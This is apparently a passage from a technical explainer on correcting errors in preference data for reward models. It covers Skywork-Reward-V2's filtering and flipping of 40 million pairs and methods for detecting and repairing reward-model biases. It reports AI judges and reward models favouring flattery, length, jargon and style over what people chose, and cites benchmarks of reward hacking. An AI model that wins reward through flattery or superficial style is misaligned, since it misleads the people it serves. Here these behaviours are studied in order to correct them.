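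The results on real data fit this distinction. On Reddit summaries, where the reference model was wrong, GPT-4o picked the doubly robust method's summaries over robust DPO's 65 percent of the time. On HH-RLHF, where Xu and colleagues suspect that some labels are wrong, the method did only about as well as robust DPO and similar methods on a general test of instruction following. They expect it to improve with a preference model that allows for labelling errors. If those errors lean towards flattery, the model would need a separate error rate for each direction, and the developer would still need trusted comparisons to estimate those rates.

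## Filtering and relabelling the crowd set

The losses in the previous section leave the crowd's labels unchanged and correct their combined effect. A developer can instead correct the crowd set itself before training. The developer trains a model on the trusted comparisons, uses it to judge every crowd comparison, and then keeps each one, discards it, or flips it so that the other reply wins. Training can then use an ordinary loss.

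In the same 500 pairs as before, the crowd and the trusted judges both chose agreement on 230 and both chose correction on 170. A perfect filter, which always predicts the trusted judges' choice, keeps those 400 pairs and discards the other 100. Every remaining label is right, but the agreeing reply still wins 57.5 percent of the time because the filter discarded 80 pairs that correction should have won and only 20 that agreement should have won. Unless the reward model can distinguish the prompts that call for agreement, an assistant trained with the usual penalty (τ = 0.1) will favour the agreeing reply by about 20 to 1, compared with 134 to 1 for the raw labels.

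Flipping the 100 pairs instead of discarding them restores an even split. But a developer who keeps every vote that matches the filter and flips the rest has replaced the crowd's votes with the filter's predictions, so the crowd set contributes only prompts and replies. If the filter favours agreement 56 percent of the time, the training data will too, and no later step corrects that error.

### How Skywork filtered 40 million pairs

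*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach at a very large scale. The team, from the open reward model publisher Skywork AI, gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. AI models had written at least part of the text in over 99 percent of the comparisons.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. For each one, an AI model recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good reply would contain, and a guideline for judging it. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs against these notes. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. Their labels, called *gold*, serve as the trusted set. AI judges produced the *silver* labels, which are much more numerous.

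The researchers repeated three steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
2. They searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to the gold pairs that the model found difficult. If the model gave the right reply a probability p of 0.5 or less, they took up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise they took up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95.
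3. They had several AI models vote on each new pair, after showing them up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels.

The second stage used no human labour. The researchers trained another reward model on gold labels alone. They kept a pair if its original label matched both this model's prediction and either the AI judges' verdict or the prediction of the best first-stage reward model. This left 26 million pairs. For an experimental version, they also flipped the labels on pairs from the 14 million they had discarded and trained on those.

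The gold set was probably tiny by comparison. Liu and colleagues say only that it had fewer than 500,000 pairs, but their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. At their estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per label, even 120,000 labels would have cost less than $85,000.

### What the human labels added

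Liu and colleagues tested the steps on an early version of the data, which had 16 million pairs. The table shows average scores on reward-model benchmarks, which mostly measure how often a model picks the reply marked as better.

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
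| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the small starting set. Flipping labels raised the final score by 4 points with human guidance but by only 0.3 without it, because the quality of the flipped labels depends on the model used to choose them.

In a separate test of a single round, filtering with AI judges alone improved the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while human filtering improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with not showing them.

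What the annotators had to work with mattered just as much. The same people labelled three comparable groups of pairs under different conditions:

| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two replies | 0.4 points |
| The AI-written notes as well | 1.1 points |
| The notes, search engines and AI assistants, under the full rules | 3.2 points |

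The first gain is weak evidence, because reward models trained on the three groups before the test had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is stronger evidence, and it suggests that a developer who pays even well-chosen people to read two replies and click on one may get very little for the money.

These results may understate what AI judges can do alone today. Many of the judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time on so much data. Newer judges would probably need less help with mathematics and code. They might not need less help with taste or flattery, where better reasoning doesn't settle what people want.

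### Why it works without a guarantee

Unlike a residual correction, filtering isn't guaranteed to be right on average, but it can produce a much better reward model if it removes many more errors than it leaves behind.

Liu and colleagues checked their filter by having people judge random samples of its decisions. People agreed with 86 percent of the labels it kept and 92 percent of those it flipped. The figures were 71 and 60 percent for a filter made from two of Skywork's older reward models.

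If the better rates hold for all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded ones, people would reject about 41 percent of the original labels. By the previous section's formula for random errors, 40 million labels with that error rate are as useful as about 1.2 million correct ones. The 26 million filtered labels, with 14 percent errors, are as useful as about 13 million correct ones, and flipping the 14 million discarded labels brings the total to about 23 million. Real errors aren't random, so these figures are rough, but they help explain why the unfiltered data was almost useless and why flipping helped so much.

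A residual correction would have struggled with the original labels. If both replies win equally often, labels with a 41 percent error rate have a correlation of only about 0.17 with the human labels. By the formula n/(1 − r²), using them in the correction would be equivalent to making the trusted set 3 percent larger. After filtering and flipping, the correlation would be about 0.76, and the correction would be equivalent to making the trusted set 2.4 times as large.

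A developer could therefore filter the crowd labels and then use them as the cheap labels in a method such as Debiased DPO. The trusted pairs used in that second step must not have been used to build the filter. Skywork used its gold pairs to choose models, find new pairs, guide the AI judges and train the gold model, so a developer who filters this way has to set some aside for the second step at the start.

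### Honest disagreement looks like error

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a brief answer to a certain kind of question and 30 percent prefer a chatty one. A filter trained on gold labels will predict that the brief answer wins, so it will keep the votes for that answer and discard the votes for the chatty one, even though none of them was a mistake. A reward model trained on the remaining votes will give the brief answer a nearly 100 percent chance of winning. This has the same effect as recording only the majority's choice, and it can change which reply comes first overall (see the section on whose judgement to use).

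Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss minority preferences. Their annotators applied the guideline for each pair instead of giving their own opinions, started with objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded any they couldn't decide. One reason to avoid conflicting preferences is that in early experiments, which the researchers describe as under-studied, mixing directly opposed preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as formatting. But a developer who removes the conflict favours the preferences of whoever wrote the guideline.

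The filter is also least reliable where gold labels are scarce. The search for difficult pairs starts from gold pairs, so it can't find weaknesses in kinds of prompts that the gold set doesn't cover. More than 95 percent of Skywork's data is in English, and AI models rated only about 6 percent of it as highly controversial. Even with similar gold examples to guide them, the AI judges matched the human labels on 84 percent of subjective pairs, compared with 93 percent of objective ones.

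Bias towards flattery is a particular danger when AI judges supply most of the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared replies with versions rewritten to be more flattering. People chose the flattering version about half the time, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Skywork's AI judges included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gold examples can correct this bias only if enough of them involve flattery.

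### What the benchmarks can't show

Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, and the version with flipped pairs averaged 88.6. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. These are large improvements, but most of the benchmarks assign each pair one right answer, using standards much like those in Skywork's guidelines. They also score only which reply the model prefers, so they can't show the loss of the minority's votes.

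One of the seven benchmarks uses real votes from Chatbot Arena. On this benchmark, a reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on 100,000 Arena votes picked the voter's choice 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for Skywork's main model. Filtering by the curators' standard therefore didn't make the model worse at predicting a typical voter, and may well have made it better. This is good evidence that the filter didn't simply replace the public's taste with Skywork's, but it doesn't show how filtering affected predictions for voters in the minority.

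Skywork's models do less well on tests built differently. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four replies to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each called for one of the styles. Of the 24 models and settings they tested, a Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at only 70 percent. Skywork's main model, which scores 6.5 points higher than that one on the usual benchmarks, reached 68 percent. Because each prompt makes the desired style clear, the test measures whether a model can adapt to a stated preference, not whether it represents people who type the same prompt and want different things.

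Skywork's scores were still good in 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork's main model at 84.1 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark built from new human prompts (Malik, 2026). The model averaged 85.6 over three benchmarks, compared with 84.1 for a version of Skill-RM that uses a 122-billion-parameter model to judge replies against explicit criteria. That version did better on JudgeBench, a test of difficult factual and reasoning questions, where it scored 85.2 and Skywork's model scored 80.0.

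*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a Skywork model with a method that judges replies against learned checklists. The Skywork model had the higher average (90.3 against 87.2) but scored lower on following precise instructions (64.1 against 81.9). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still ranks Skywork's version with flipped pairs first in its RM-Bench comparison, at 96.0, but that figure matches the one Skywork reported and doesn't appear to come from a new test.

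### Repairing one known bias

If developers already know that a reward model overrates length or jargon, they may not need to filter millions of pairs. They can write a few hundred pairs that penalise the fault and train the model a little further on them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They first measured these biases in four reward models trained on an older Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs, which Skywork also used as the starting point for its new models. For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote 100 replies to exaggerate the feature, and three people compared each exaggerated reply with a plainer version. Across the five biases, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time on average.

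The bias was partly in the training data. When only one of two replies used a list, that reply was labelled as the better one 65.5 percent of the time. A carefully selected starting set can therefore pass on an unintended preference for style.

To make a repair pair, the researchers took a comparison in which neither reply had the bias and had GPT-4o add it to the losing reply, leaving the winner unchanged. The new pair teaches the reward model not to prefer a worse reply because it contains, for example, jargon. They mixed these pairs with ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons to keep the model from drifting.

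The repair reduced average disagreement with people to 32.5 percent and left scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark, almost unchanged. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. But the results varied greatly between biases:

| Bias | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
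| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

The reward models had already chosen flattering replies less often than people did, so penalising flattery moved them further from people's choices. For list formatting, the models and people had matched before the repair. A constructed pair shows which way to push the model but not how far, so the developer needs trusted comparisons to find out whether there is a bias at all and when to stop correcting it. If the developer wants people's considered preferences, three quick judgements per pair may be the wrong standard, and the flattery result may not count as a failure.

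### Finding the bias first

A developer can repair only the biases on the list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to discover biases automatically. It trains a language model to propose reasons why a reward model preferred one reply to another, such as "restates the user's details". It then tests each reason by adding the feature to the losing reply, which should raise that reply's score, and removing it from the winning reply, which should lower that one's score.

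To look for biases, they ran this on 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept a reason only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human label. For one model, this produced six suspected biases, including padding, prestigious language, overconfident wording and precise statements of uncertainty.

For each bias, they took 500 comparisons from the older Skywork dataset and had GPT-4o add the bias to the losing reply. In a second pass, GPT-4o discarded pairs in which the original winner was no longer clearly better. That left 811, 775 and 528 repair pairs for the three reward models. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained each model on the same total number of pairs, using only ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on two tests of how well reward models resist superficial cues.

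| Reward model and test | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With repair pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

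The control matters because more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench came from training on more ordinary data. The repair pairs clearly helped the two older models on both tests. For the Skywork model, they improved on ordinary data by less than half a point, and its score on flattery fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

The method also relies on AI models to decide what counts as a bias. GPT-5.5 grouped and filtered the suspected biases, and GPT-4o judged the quality of the rewritten replies. Precise statements of uncertainty are useful unless the numbers are made up, so a reward model trained to penalise them could learn to reward unjustified confidence. Before using such a list of suspected biases, a developer should have trusted judges compare a few dozen matched pairs for each one.

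Editing the reward model directly sometimes works better than training it on constructed pairs. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the reward model's final layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score. They find the direction in those features that varies with an attribute such as length, then reduce its influence on the score as much as possible without losing much accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Across five reward models, this raised accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply has the more attractive style, from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. Further training on constructed pairs raised it to 54.5 percent.

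The same experiments show that a good benchmark average can hide a model's reliance on style. On Chatbot Arena comparisons selected because style favoured the response the voter rejected, the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model matched the voter's choice only 22.9 percent of the time. Constructed pairs raised this to 26.5 percent and the edit raised it to 39.7 percent, so even the edited model followed style over the voter's choice in most of these cases.
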